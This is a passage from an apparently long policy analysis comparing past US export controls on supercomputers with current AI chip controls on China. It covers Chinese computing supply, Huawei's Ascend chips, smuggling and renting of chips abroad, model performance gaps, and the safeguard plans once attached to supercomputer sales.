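High-bandwidth memory is a further obstacle. It is made of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data much faster than ordinary memory can. Without it, an AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data, as TaihuLight's processors did on the HPCG benchmark. The United States did not restrict this memory until December 2024. *Hard Then, Harder Now* quotes the analyst Gregory Allen, who wrote that Chinese firms had been able to buy "massive volumes" of it before then. Some of them probably still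 have some left.

Among the older cases, only the Soviet Union and China before the 1990s faced anything similar, because CoCom also restricted chipmaking equipment. The Bucy Report of 1976 argued that export controls should focus on the know-how for designing and making products. But American and West German firms still helped to build the Soviet Union's most advanced chip factory, and the CIA blamed the Soviet lag in chips mainly on poor management. The Cold War therefore offers little evidence of how strict equipment controls would affect a well-run chip industry.

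### One machine or a whole industry

A supercomputer programme needs a large batch of processors every few years. AI companies buy them continuously.

| Machine or purchase | Processors |
|---|---|
| Largest Param 8600, 1992 | 320 |
| Tianhe-2, 2013 | 80,000 |
| LineShine, 2025 | about 45,000 |
| H200s that one Chinese company could buy under licence, 2026 | up to 100,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |

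The figure for a single company comes from *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), which adds that most of these chips had to stay outside the mainland. The figure is a legal limit, so it does not show how many chips a company wants. Alibaba's budget gives a rough idea of demand. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba's capital spending was 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) from July to September, 60% more than a year earlier. If half of that went on AI servers, and each chip cost $50,000 including its share of the server, Alibaba was buying about 300,000 chips a year. Both assumptions are guesses, but even if the estimate is three times too high, Alibaba would still need more processors each year than Tianhe-2 had.

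Limits on chip manufacturing constrain an AI industry more than a supercomputer project because the AI industry needs far more chips. Suppose a factory fits 60 large chips on each silicon wafer, half of them work, and it can process 5,000 wafers a month. It could make LineShine's 45,000 processors in about nine days and an AI order of 600,000 chips in four months. If only one chip in five works, LineShine's processors would take about three weeks and the AI order ten months. A government might accept that much waste to get a flagship supercomputer, but an AI industry that needs several such orders every year would need many more factories or better ones.

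The equipment controls therefore matter much more for AI than they did for supercomputers. Several Chinese AI chip firms, including Biren and Moore Threads, design chips but depend on other companies to make them, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*. Biren says it has already moved to Chinese suppliers. But an industry analyst told Yicai Global that even firms with enough orders may have to reconsider how much manufacturing capacity they can get, and when.

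### Is an AI chip easier to control than a Cray?

Goodman and colleagues listed six traits that make a computer hard to track, and an AI chip has most of them. Unlike a Cray, it fits in a bag. Owners can add more chips as needed, because they are designed to work together in thousands. The chips also reach users through server makers, dealers and cloud companies, often via third countries, while Cray dealt directly with its few customers.

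AI chips are harder to control than supercomputers were because there are far more of them. Cray delivered about seven machines a year, and even the most confident computer makers of 1995 thought they could track only several thousand. The H200s in Hong Kong alone are roughly a hundred times that number. The study also expected a wide market for machines priced below half a million dollars, and a single AI chip costs much less than that.

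Ageing hardware has so far been less of a problem for the AI chip controls than it was for the supercomputer controls. Cloud companies still use most of their recent AI chips, which limits the second-hand market, but they will eventually sell these chips.

A few smuggled chips are of little use for training a leading AI model. An H200 uses up to about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to about 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as a small city. They also cost billions of dollars, which only a few companies in China can spend. A data centre that large is hard to hide, even though individual chips are easy to lose track of. The November rule therefore counts the total computing power in a data centre, whereas the old Mtops limits applied to one machine at a time. The rule works only outside China, because American officials can't inspect data centres inside the country.

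A list of physical traits doesn't account for renting. A data centre in Malaysia can keep every chip where the seller delivered it and still do all its work for a company in Beijing. Building location tracking into chips, as some have proposed, would not solve this problem on its own.

Chipmaking equipment resembles a Cray much more than chips do. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features on chips. It sells a few dozen a year for well over $100 million each, and its own engineers install and maintain them. Older lithography machines are more common and harder to track, but they are still far easier to count than chips. In this respect, the controls on equipment look sounder than the controls on chips.

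### A stronger target

India had little money for supercomputers in 1988. C-DAC's budget for its first three years was worth $21 million to $27 million. Alibaba now invests about $83 million a day, which is more than that entire budget even after adjusting for inflation, and it invests the equivalent of Tianhe-2's price in about five days.

Chinese chip designers also have a much larger market than C-DAC had. C-DAC's first 30 sales brought in perhaps $10.5 million over several years. Alibaba's cloud business took in almost 61 billion yuan ($9 billion) in a single quarter of 2026, 53% more than a year earlier, according to Chan. Alibaba also designs AI chips, and in September its chief executive called the newest one the most powerful in China.

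The Soviet Union had money and excellent engineers but made poor use of foreign technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes Soviet managers who made British exporters of chemical equipment change an instruction from "open valve A" to "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise". Soviet factories also had few direct links with one another, so successful techniques spread slowly. Lind and Mastanduno think China is much better at absorbing foreign technology, because its firms compete, sell to the world and improve on foreign designs.

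China's chip designers have another advantage over C-DAC, which owed its protected home market to American restrictions. Beijing has itself restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology. If Washington dropped its controls, Chinese chips might still have some protection from Nvidia. This makes it harder to work out what would have happened without American controls than it was for India, which wanted both the Param and the Cray.

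China is therefore better placed than either country to build what it can't buy, but it also has more to build. C-DAC never had to make a processor or the equipment for making one.

### Do the old controls predict the new ones?

James Lewis, a former export control negotiator, expects the AI chip controls to fail as the Mtops limits on supercomputers did. He writes in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that those limits failed because buyers could combine chips that were below the limit, and because chips improved so quickly that the limit was always out of date. He concludes that the likely result of the AI controls is a stronger Chinese chip industry.

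The first reason applies only partly to AI. By 2000 anyone could combine ordinary computers because nobody restricted the parts. China can combine weaker AI chips too, but it has to get hundreds of thousands of them, either from its own constrained factories or from American companies that need licences to sell them. It also pays for more electricity and networking to do the same work.

Progress in chips is a more serious objection, though how serious depends on what the controls are for. Designing a particular warhead took as much calculation in 2000 as in 1990, so ordinary computers eventually became fast enough. If the United States wants to deny China a particular AI capability, ordinary chips will probably become fast enough for that too, and sooner, because better software reduces the computing it needs. If the aim is only to keep Chinese companies behind American ones, the computing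 needed to catch up rises as the leading companies buy more chips. A limit can then stay useful for longer, if BIS doesn't raise it as quickly as it raised the Mtops limits.

Defenders of the controls answer Lewis mainly by pointing to manufacturing. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours strict controls, argues that China still can't reliably produce advanced lithography tools, high-bandwidth memory or chip design software. It also points out that China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, years before the controls on AI chips. That date is good evidence that the controls didn't start China's chip drive, but they could still have made it much larger.

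FDD is less convincing on smuggling. It treats the black market as proof that the controls work, since smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches and at high prices. High prices would be evidence of scarcity, but FDD gives no price figures. It is also hard to see what evidence could show that the controls had failed if smuggling is taken as proof that they work.

Lewis and the defenders disagree less about equipment than they seem to. In an earlier article for CSIS, Lewis wrote that blocking equipment sales had "set China back years", and recommended selling China chips but not the technology to make them. He doesn't repeat this in the CEPA article, but he does count some controls on know-how, such as those on the design of military jet engine parts, among the few successes. Lewis and FDD therefore disagree mainly about whether to refuse China the chips as well. Lewis thinks refusing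 them gives Chinese factories customers they would not otherwise have, while FDD thinks selling them would let China stockpile chips and learn from them.

Even the equipment controls depend on cooperation from other governments, because much of the best equipment comes from Japan and the Netherlands. Lind and Mastanduno expect that cooperation to weaken as the list of restricted goods grows, as it did under CoCom. Toshiba's machine-tool subsidiary, for example, turned down Soviet requests for milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers until it learned that French firms were already selling similar machines.

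## Have AI chip controls slowed China, sped up its own chips, or both?

The controls have probably done both. Chinese AI developers have less computing power than they would if they could buy freely from Nvidia, and Chinese chip designers have customers who used to ignore them. Arguments about the controls often fail to separate how much computing power Chinese developers can use, from any source, from how fast China's own chip industry is growing.

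### Where China's computing power comes from

Early in 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every AI chip available to Chinese companies. It counted them in H100-equivalents, so a chip with half the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, counts as half a unit. The measure leaves out memory and software, which can matter as much as peak speed.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
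|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A colleague at ChinaTalk worked backwards from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models and got almost the same total. He acknowledged that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

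On these figures, Chinese chips supplied only about a third of China's computing power. The total was about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that leading chip designers had sold worldwide, or 9% without the rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, puts China's share of the computing power sold since 2022 at about 10% and America's at 72%. Epoch counts chips by where they end up, so its 10% is best compared with ChinaTalk's 9%, and the two estimates agree fairly well.

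Smuggling is especially hard to estimate. Epoch's own median is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, almost half as much again as ChinaTalk's.

### Signs of shortage

Chinese companies were unusually direct about the November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training of the company's next models, Chan reported. The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Bankers also stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

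Overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI computing available to Chinese firms. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected this capacity to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That increase alone is about twice what Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, will make in 2026. If the rule works, Chinese factories can't make up for the lost capacity in 2027.

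Developers were short of chips before November 2026 too. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire writes that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI laboratories, has repeatedly called computing power its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper. *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*, by Creative Strategies, reports that Moonshot AI paused new subscriptions in July 2026 after demand for its newly released Kimi K3 model nearly used up its server capacity. By November, DeepSeek and other buyers faced waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips.

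The shortage is partly due to a lack of money. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan blamed both the export controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. McGuire thinks Chinese companies spend less mainly because they can't get the chips. That is partly right, but China's six leading AI firms would probably have been outspent in an open market too, since Epoch finds that they earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

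### How far behind are Chinese models?

If chips decided everything, Chinese models would be years behind. They are months behind.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best publicly released American models. Across nine benchmarks in five areas, the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, according to Digital Today. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to reach American scores. Since 2023 that lag has averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14.

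On the same index, Epoch AI finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. This gap is only indirect evidence about China, although Chinese companies have favoured open models.

The estimated gap in months between American and Chinese models depends on how you measure it. Suppose American models score 148 in January and 152 in April, and a Chinese model scores 150 in July. The Chinese model is six months behind the first American model and three months behind the second. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 150 halfway between January and April, which makes the gap four and a half months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers fitted lines like this because companies release models at irregular intervals.

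The gap looks smallest when measured in performance rather than months. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 found that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). Converting that figure into months would require knowing how fast scores were rising. The gap also varies by subject. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 did significantly worse on hacking tasks than the newest leading models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

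The controls have not yet opened a large and growing gap between American and Chinese models. They may still have had an effect that other factors partly offset. China has strong researchers, American laboratories publish some of their methods, and a developer that follows can skip the leader's failed experiments. With more chips, Chinese developers might have closed the remaining gap of seven or eight months. More chips would also have made it easier for them to serve customers, which benchmarks don't measure.

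### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's AI chips are called Ascend. The speeds below come from ChinaTalk, Huawei's plans and Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), the most detailed public study of Huawei's output.

| Chip | On sale | Peak speed (H100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 2024 | 0.3 |
| Ascend 910C | 2024 | 0.8 |
| Ascend 950 | 2026 | 0.5 |
| Ascend 960 | due 2027 | about 1 |
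| Ascend 970 | due late 2028 | about 2 |
| Nvidia B200 | late 2024 | 2.5 |

Huawei's Ascend 950 is slower than the older 910C, probably because of who makes it. Many of the 910C's processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through a front company. The 950 depends much more on the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, so the drop in speed is a rough measure of what Huawei lost when it had to rely on factories at home.

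The 950 has features the 910C lacks, including support for the low-precision arithmetic that AI models increasingly use. But Epoch puts Huawei about four years behind Nvidia and expects it to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. C-DAC's machines were five or six years behind the frontier, but C-DAC could buy its processors.

In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the release of the training version of its Ascend 960 chip by nine months, while admitting that supply could not keep up with demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). That version is now due in the first quarter of 2027, and each 960 should be about twice as fast as its predecessor, according to *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (Открытые системы, 2026).

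Output is also growing quickly. Epoch estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

The other Chinese designers are much smaller than Huawei. ChinaTalk's count of cumulative sales puts Huawei at about 700,000 H100-equivalents and the others combined at about 200,000.

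| Designer | Chips sold | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 700,800 |
| Alibaba | 470,000 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 |
| Baidu | 200,000 | 25,800 |

Enflame, Iluvatar, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren had sold fewer than 200,000 chips between them. Alibaba's total predates the chip that its chief executive described in September as China's most powerful.

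### What limits Chinese output

SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, so its best process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's process for Nvidia's next chips fits 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030.

Designers can make up for large transistors with a larger die, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch gives an example in which 70% of small phone chips (137 square millimetres) work. At the same defect rate, only 18% of dies the size of the 910C's (665 square millimetres) would work, and 35% of dies the size of the 950's (400 square millimetres). Huawei probably shrank the 950's dies for this reason. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, while TSMC takes around three months for similar chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion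 in AI chip revenue this year*.

High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit for now. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the controls on it took effect, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, has only begun to produce high-bandwidth memory.

Huawei has adapted by splitting the Ascend 950 into two versions, one for each stage of answering a question with an AI model. The model first reads the whole question, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes the answer piece by piece, which depends mostly on fast memory. The 950PR handles the first stage and appears to use ordinary memory that CXMT can make in quantity. Huawei keeps the scarce fast memory for the 950DT, which handles the second stage.

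Huawei hopes to get around the lithography limit from about 2030 by stacking two layers of processor circuits. It is trying this on phone chips first and reports a 54% gain in density. The export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding the layers, which may be one reason Huawei chose this method. But Nvidia is expected to stack circuits in 2028, with much smaller transistors.

### Chinese and American supply in 2026

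The supply of computing power is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each. Epoch's estimates for 2026 work out as follows.

| Chip | Number | Speed (H100 = 1) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 160,000 |
| All Huawei | 1.5 million | 0.59 on average | 880,000 |
| All Nvidia | 5.9 million | 3.9 on average | 23 million |

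Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is about 15% as fast, so its output of computing power is a little under 4% of Nvidia's. Given the uncertainty in Epoch's estimates, the share could be as high as 6%.

Huawei and Nvidia are not the only AI chip designers in their countries. If other Chinese designers add 29% to Huawei's output, as in ChinaTalk's totals, Chinese supply is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. McGuire estimates that Google's own AI chips added 34% to Nvidia's output in 2025. At that rate, American supply is about 31 million, and China's share is still just under 4%. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei's output is 1–2% of American production.

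About 43% of Huawei's 2026 output, in H100-equivalents, depends on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled (all of the 910Cs and 80,000 of the 950DTs). Epoch estimates that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than in 2026, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million. China's chip output this year may therefore overstate what it can produce without foreign memory.

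The gap in supply is about 25 to 1, much wider than the gap in computing power each country holds, which is about 7 to 1 based on Epoch's customs figures. Foreign chips account for much of the difference.

### Nvidia's falling share

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). An analyst at Hutong Research told Kok and colleagues that Nvidia still had 55% in 2025. In 2026 Huang said its share had dropped to zero, though Nvidia sold some licensed chips there that year. Huawei's Eric Xu said in the autumn that Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Some analysts expect Chinese chips to take 90% of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's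 domestic market*.

These shares are good evidence that Chinese chips are replacing imported ones, but they are a poor measure of how much computing power China has. The domestic share can reach 90% because local output rises or because imports stop. The market figures also leave out most of the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, as well as smuggled ones.

### Ways of doing without

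Chinese developers have used several methods besides buying Chinese chips.

BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reports that Chinese developers have concentrated on training models more efficiently, partly by using less precise calculations. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says chip scarcity probably encouraged many of these methods. That is plausible, but efficient methods also save money for companies with plenty of chips, so some would have appeared anyway. Chinese developers also publish a lot, so American developers can use the same methods on more hardware.

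Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Distance matters little if all the chips for a training run are in one place, though ChinaTalk had doubted, because of the distance, that rented chips were much use for large runs.

**Clusters of weaker chips.** Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 Ascend 910Cs, which have a combined peak of about 300 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's standard 72-chip rack reaches about 180 with B200s. Huawei gets the higher figure by using five times as many chips, spread over 16 racks, much as C-DAC used large numbers of slow processors.

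Huawei's next system is to join 8,192 chips in eight groups of 16 racks, with 64 chips in each rack. Chips in the same rack exchange data quickly, but messages between distant chips share connections that can become congested. Performance therefore depends on software that keeps related work close together, and Huawei has not published figures showing how well this works. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

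Training AI models on Chinese chips remains difficult. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. More recently Meituan, a delivery company, has said it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Techbuzzchina's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. Training large models on Chinese chips may therefore now be possible, but Epoch AI, in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, expects developers to keep choosing Western chips for training when they can get them.

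### Did the controls cause the growth?

As with the Param and TaihuLight, the dates rule out the simplest explanation, that export controls started the work. Huawei released the software for its AI chips in 2018. TSMC made the first Ascend 910 until 2020, when the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories. Production then stopped, which was the first clear effect of the controls on the Ascend line.

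China's government began its largest effort to build up the whole domestic chip industry in 2014 and 2015, before the AI chip controls. It aimed to supply 70% of the country's chips by 2025 but reached about 30%. Public funding since the effort began is an estimated $150 billion.

Spending was already rising before the 2022 controls, and it kept rising after them. The national chip fund raised roughly 139 billion yuan in its first round in 2014, 204 billion in its second in 2019 and 344 billion in its third in 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. Growth accelerated somewhat, but three rounds are too few to establish a trend, and the United States had already put Huawei on the Entity List before the second round.

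Figures for chipmaking equipment are more persuasive. Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell report in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* that Chinese firms supplied about 10–15% of the domestic market before the controls tightened, despite years of subsidies. Their share rose to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the official target of 30%. It is 40% in etching and thin-film deposition, two of the main steps in making a chip.

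On this account, Chinese chipmakers became more willing to buy local equipment. They had long resisted official pressure to do so because foreign machines were better. Once they feared losing their foreign suppliers, they had their own reason to try local ones, and toolmakers improve fastest when real factories use their machines. The studies of Chinese firms under the 2007 rule fit this mechanism. It is also the best answer to the objection that China wanted self-sufficiency anyway, since the government had wanted it for years without achieving it.

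Beijing has itself told companies to avoid American AI chips unless absolutely necessary, and it has not let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Just after the United States announced in December 2025 that it would allow H200 sales, McGuire argued that China had almost certainly refused the weaker H20 as a tactic to get better chips. That argument is less convincing now that Beijing has been reluctant to admit the H200 too. It may be bargaining for something better still, but a real preference for Chinese chips now looks at least as likely. Without American controls, Beijing would have had a weaker case for telling companies to avoid American chips, and companies would have had more reason to resist.

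### Acceleration against delay

CSIS makes the strongest case that the controls sped up China's own chip industry. It accepts, though, that they have kept China from making chips much beyond the 7-nanometre generation and have slowed the use of large AI models. It also says the gains in equipment probably came mostly from factories making older kinds of chip, which are not what AI needs. But it argues that any American advantage may be short-lived, while the industry the controls helped to create will last.

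CSIS links a 9.8% fall in Chinese chip output in 2022 to the controls, but they only began that October, so the figure doesn't support the claim that they slowed China or the claim that they sped up its own chips.

McGuire argues from the quantity of computing that the controls have slowed China overall. In his median scenario Huawei made 400,000 chips in 2025, and in his "aggressive" one 800,000. Epoch later estimated 800,000, double his median, but the gap in computing is so large that his conclusion still holds. He concedes that production figures are uncertain and that China equals or surpasses the United States in research talent, data and electricity. But he hardly considers whether the controls made Huawei grow faster. Epoch agrees that the controls have held Huawei back, though it also describes a way they could help the company. Shortages push Chinese developers onto Ascend chips,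 where they find software faults that Huawei can then fix.

A rough calculation suggests that China has lost more computing power from the controls than it has gained. McGuire says China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If Chinese companies could buy 20% of Nvidia's output in 2026, they would get 4.6 million H100-equivalents. At about $40,000 for a current Nvidia chip, that would cost over $70 billion, which is probably more than they could afford. Half as much would still be 2.3 million, or 2.6 times Huawei's entire output, so the loss would exceed the gain even if every Ascend chip made this year were a result of the controls, which isn't the case. Renting and smuggling have made up part of the loss.

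The balance could change by 2030. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch thinks Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. A tenth to a fifth of Nvidia's expected output in 2028 would be about 10 million to nearly 20 million. An industry that the controls helped build could then supply China with about as much as it would otherwise have imported. But this would be true only if the memory factories produce as much as planned, Nvidia's output stops growing after 2028, and Huawei would have made almost no AI chips without the controls.

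## Do refusals give up a means of supervising how computers are used?

When the United States sold India's weather service a Cray, it also gained a say in who could use the machine, which it didn't have over India's own Param. Some supporters of sales therefore argue that a refusal gives up leverage, a supplier's ability to obtain conditions or information because the buyer depends on it. The value of that leverage depends on how well the supervision worked, and in China there was hardly any supervision by the late 1990s.

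### What a supplier could demand

Under the 1984 arrangement between the United States and Japan, the Commerce Department at first agreed on security conditions informally with the few manufacturers for each sale. After the two governments renegotiated the arrangement in 1991, each had 30 days to review the other's licence applications. The conditions depended on the buyer's country, and Goodman and colleagues describe five tiers.

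| Buyer's country | Conditions |
|---|---|
| United States and Japan | None |
| Major allies, such as Britain and France | Minimal |
| A somewhat larger group, such as South Korea and Sweden | Safeguard plan |
| Others | Safeguard plan, certified by the buyer's government |
| Restricted countries, such as Iran | All safeguards, but the government usually refused a licence |

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) listed 36 conditions that officials could impose on a sale. The buyer might have to guard the computer around the clock, read the usage logs every day and keep them for at least a year. Guards could stop a running program and inspect its output. The seller's staff might have to be present whenever anyone opened an account or assigned a password. An independent consultant could audit the site every quarter, at the buyer's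 expense.

The most thorough conditions concerned the programs. For example, a scientist at a weather service might want to run a new storm model. She could write and test it in a development mode, where the seller's staff could limit how much of the computer she used. Before she could run it at full power, the guards and the seller's representatives had to certify that it matched the approved use. The system then locked the program against changes. During each full run, the operating system recorded a statistical profile of the program's behavior for inspectors to check.

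These conditions were enforceable because the buyer depended on the seller. Only the seller maintained the machine and had access to its operating system's source code. The seller kept a minimum of spare parts on site, out of reach of the buyer's staff, and the US government could refuse to license more if the buyer broke the rules. Officials could also intervene when the buyer wanted an upgrade. The Bureau of Industry and Security later told exporters to rate the whole upgraded machine, including the part the customer already had.

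Officials estimated that each log would take five minutes and each monthly report half an hour. Guards, auditors and resident engineers must have cost far more than this paperwork. Banks, insurers and reservation systems usually qualified for lighter conditions.

### The engineers who wanted the weather service's Cray

In May 1992, Indian newspapers complained of "American highhandedness" over the weather service's computer. The Times of India reported that engineers had asked to use it for "urgent calculations" on a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, but had to leave without using it. Auerbach writes that Cray officials cited these articles as proof that the safeguards worked.

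The articles are fairly good evidence, because the complaint came from the Indian side rather than Cray. But they show only that an open request failed. Someone who meant to cheat would more likely have asked a weather scientist with a valid account to run the calculation, and that misuse would not have reached the newspapers.

The incident is also supposed to show that supervision drives users to unsupervised machines. About four years earlier, the rule had already helped prompt the defence laboratories to begin PACE, a computer that no American could inspect. If engineers still wanted the Cray in 1992, Indian machines were probably not yet an adequate replacement. The conditions also seem to have delayed the aircraft and missile programmes somewhat.

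Goodman and colleagues excluded one-of-a-kind machines under a safeguard plan from their estimate of computing power in countries of concern. In effect, they assumed, but did not test, that supervision kept those machines away from weapons designers.

### Checks after delivery

Sellers could not station engineers beside every computer once there were thousands of them. Under the 1996 rules, civilian buyers no longer needed a licence for most machines, so they needed no safeguard plan either. Exporters decided for themselves whether a customer was civilian. For most of these machines, the only supervision left was a possible visit after delivery.

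China had long refused such visits, citing its sovereignty. In April 1997 William Reinsch of the Commerce Department told Congress that 47 American supercomputers were in use there. In January 1998, according to Johnston, the Republican majority of a Senate subcommittee reported that American officials had not checked any supercomputer exported to China, either before licensing it or after delivery. The Chinese government said it had bought large computers through normal trade for weather forecasting, earthquake prevention and research, and had broken no agreement.

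To support the checks that Congress had made compulsory in its 1998 defence act, exporters had to send the Commerce Department details of the user within 30 days of shipment, according to the Acronym Institute. In June 1998 China agreed to allow checks, but on terms that left it in control:

- It treated American requests as non-binding.
- A Chinese ministry would carry out each check, and American officials could attend only by invitation.
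- No check could take place more than six months after the computer arrived.

By mid-November 1998, one check had been completed under the agreement and another was pending. In the first nine months of that year, exporters had notified the Commerce Department of 434 planned sales to China. Most of these machines would never be checked, because the agreement did not cover earlier deliveries or computers that civilian buyers could import without a licence.

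More visits would not have revealed much. GAO found in 1998 that a visit established only where a computer was, and officials at the American weapons laboratories said users could easily hide what they were doing. An expert could learn more from the machine's internal data, but this was expensive and intrusive. The Commerce Department told GAO that it no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and was not monitoring any computer remotely. The 36 conditions of 1996 are therefore better evidence of what the government could demand than of what it did.

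American officials learned of the most serious Russian case from the buyer. In February 1997 Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had obtained computers from Silicon Graphics for a nuclear weapons laboratory. The company said Russian officials had told it the machines were for environmental science. Johnston notes that the Commerce Department's own directory of Russian defence facilities listed the laboratory under the name the company knew. Gary Milhollin told Congress that without Mikhailov's boast, Americans would probably never have heard of the sale.

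A case in China turned out better for the supplier. In December 1996 a Hong Kong dealer sold a computer made by the American firm Sun to a Chinese scientific institute, but it ended up at a different address in Changsha. A Commerce Department official asked the embassy in Beijing about the new owner and passed the answer to Sun, which tried to get the computer back. China's trade ministry said that the buyer had military ties and that the stated end use was fictitious, but it would not help recover the computer. Even so, the computer was back in the United States by November 1997, perhaps because the buyer or the dealer wanted to keep doing business with Sun. No foreign supplier could have recalled a Galaxy-3, because China built that computer itself.

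In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1998 requirements. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that many critics still considered the checks ineffective. The standard plan in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, from after 2006, was less demanding than the full list of 1996. It allowed short-notice inspections and required two years of logs, but it did not put the seller's engineers on site and required guards to inspect the logs only as far as necessary. The Export Administration Regulations still required safeguard plans for high-performance computers in August 2026, so this means of supervision still exists in law.

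### When a supervised sale is safer than a refusal

Suppose a supplier can either sell a 10-gigaflops machine under supervision or refuse, in which case the buyer builds a 4-gigaflops machine and gives weapons designers half the time on it, equivalent to 2 gigaflops. The sale leaves the designers with less computing power only if they can secretly use less than a fifth of the imported machine's capacity. It seems possible to hold them to that if guards read the logs every day, but a supplier that makes one visit in the first six months, or none, would not know whether they had stayed under the limit.

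The calculation changes if the buyer builds its own machine anyway. The designers then have their 2 gigaflops with or without the import, and whatever they divert from the import is extra. India imported a Cray and built the Param and PACE at the same time. A supervised sale reduces unsupervised computing only if it replaces domestic work, and the Indian government did not intend to let that happen. The supplier still gains some information, since its engineers see who uses the machine and for what.

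Another objection is that supervision may come too late. A supplier that discovers misuse can withhold spare parts, but it cannot take back a finished calculation. This matters a great deal if the buyer needs only a few runs to improve a warhead, and less if the work takes years and needs constant support, such as maintaining a large arsenal without nuclear tests.

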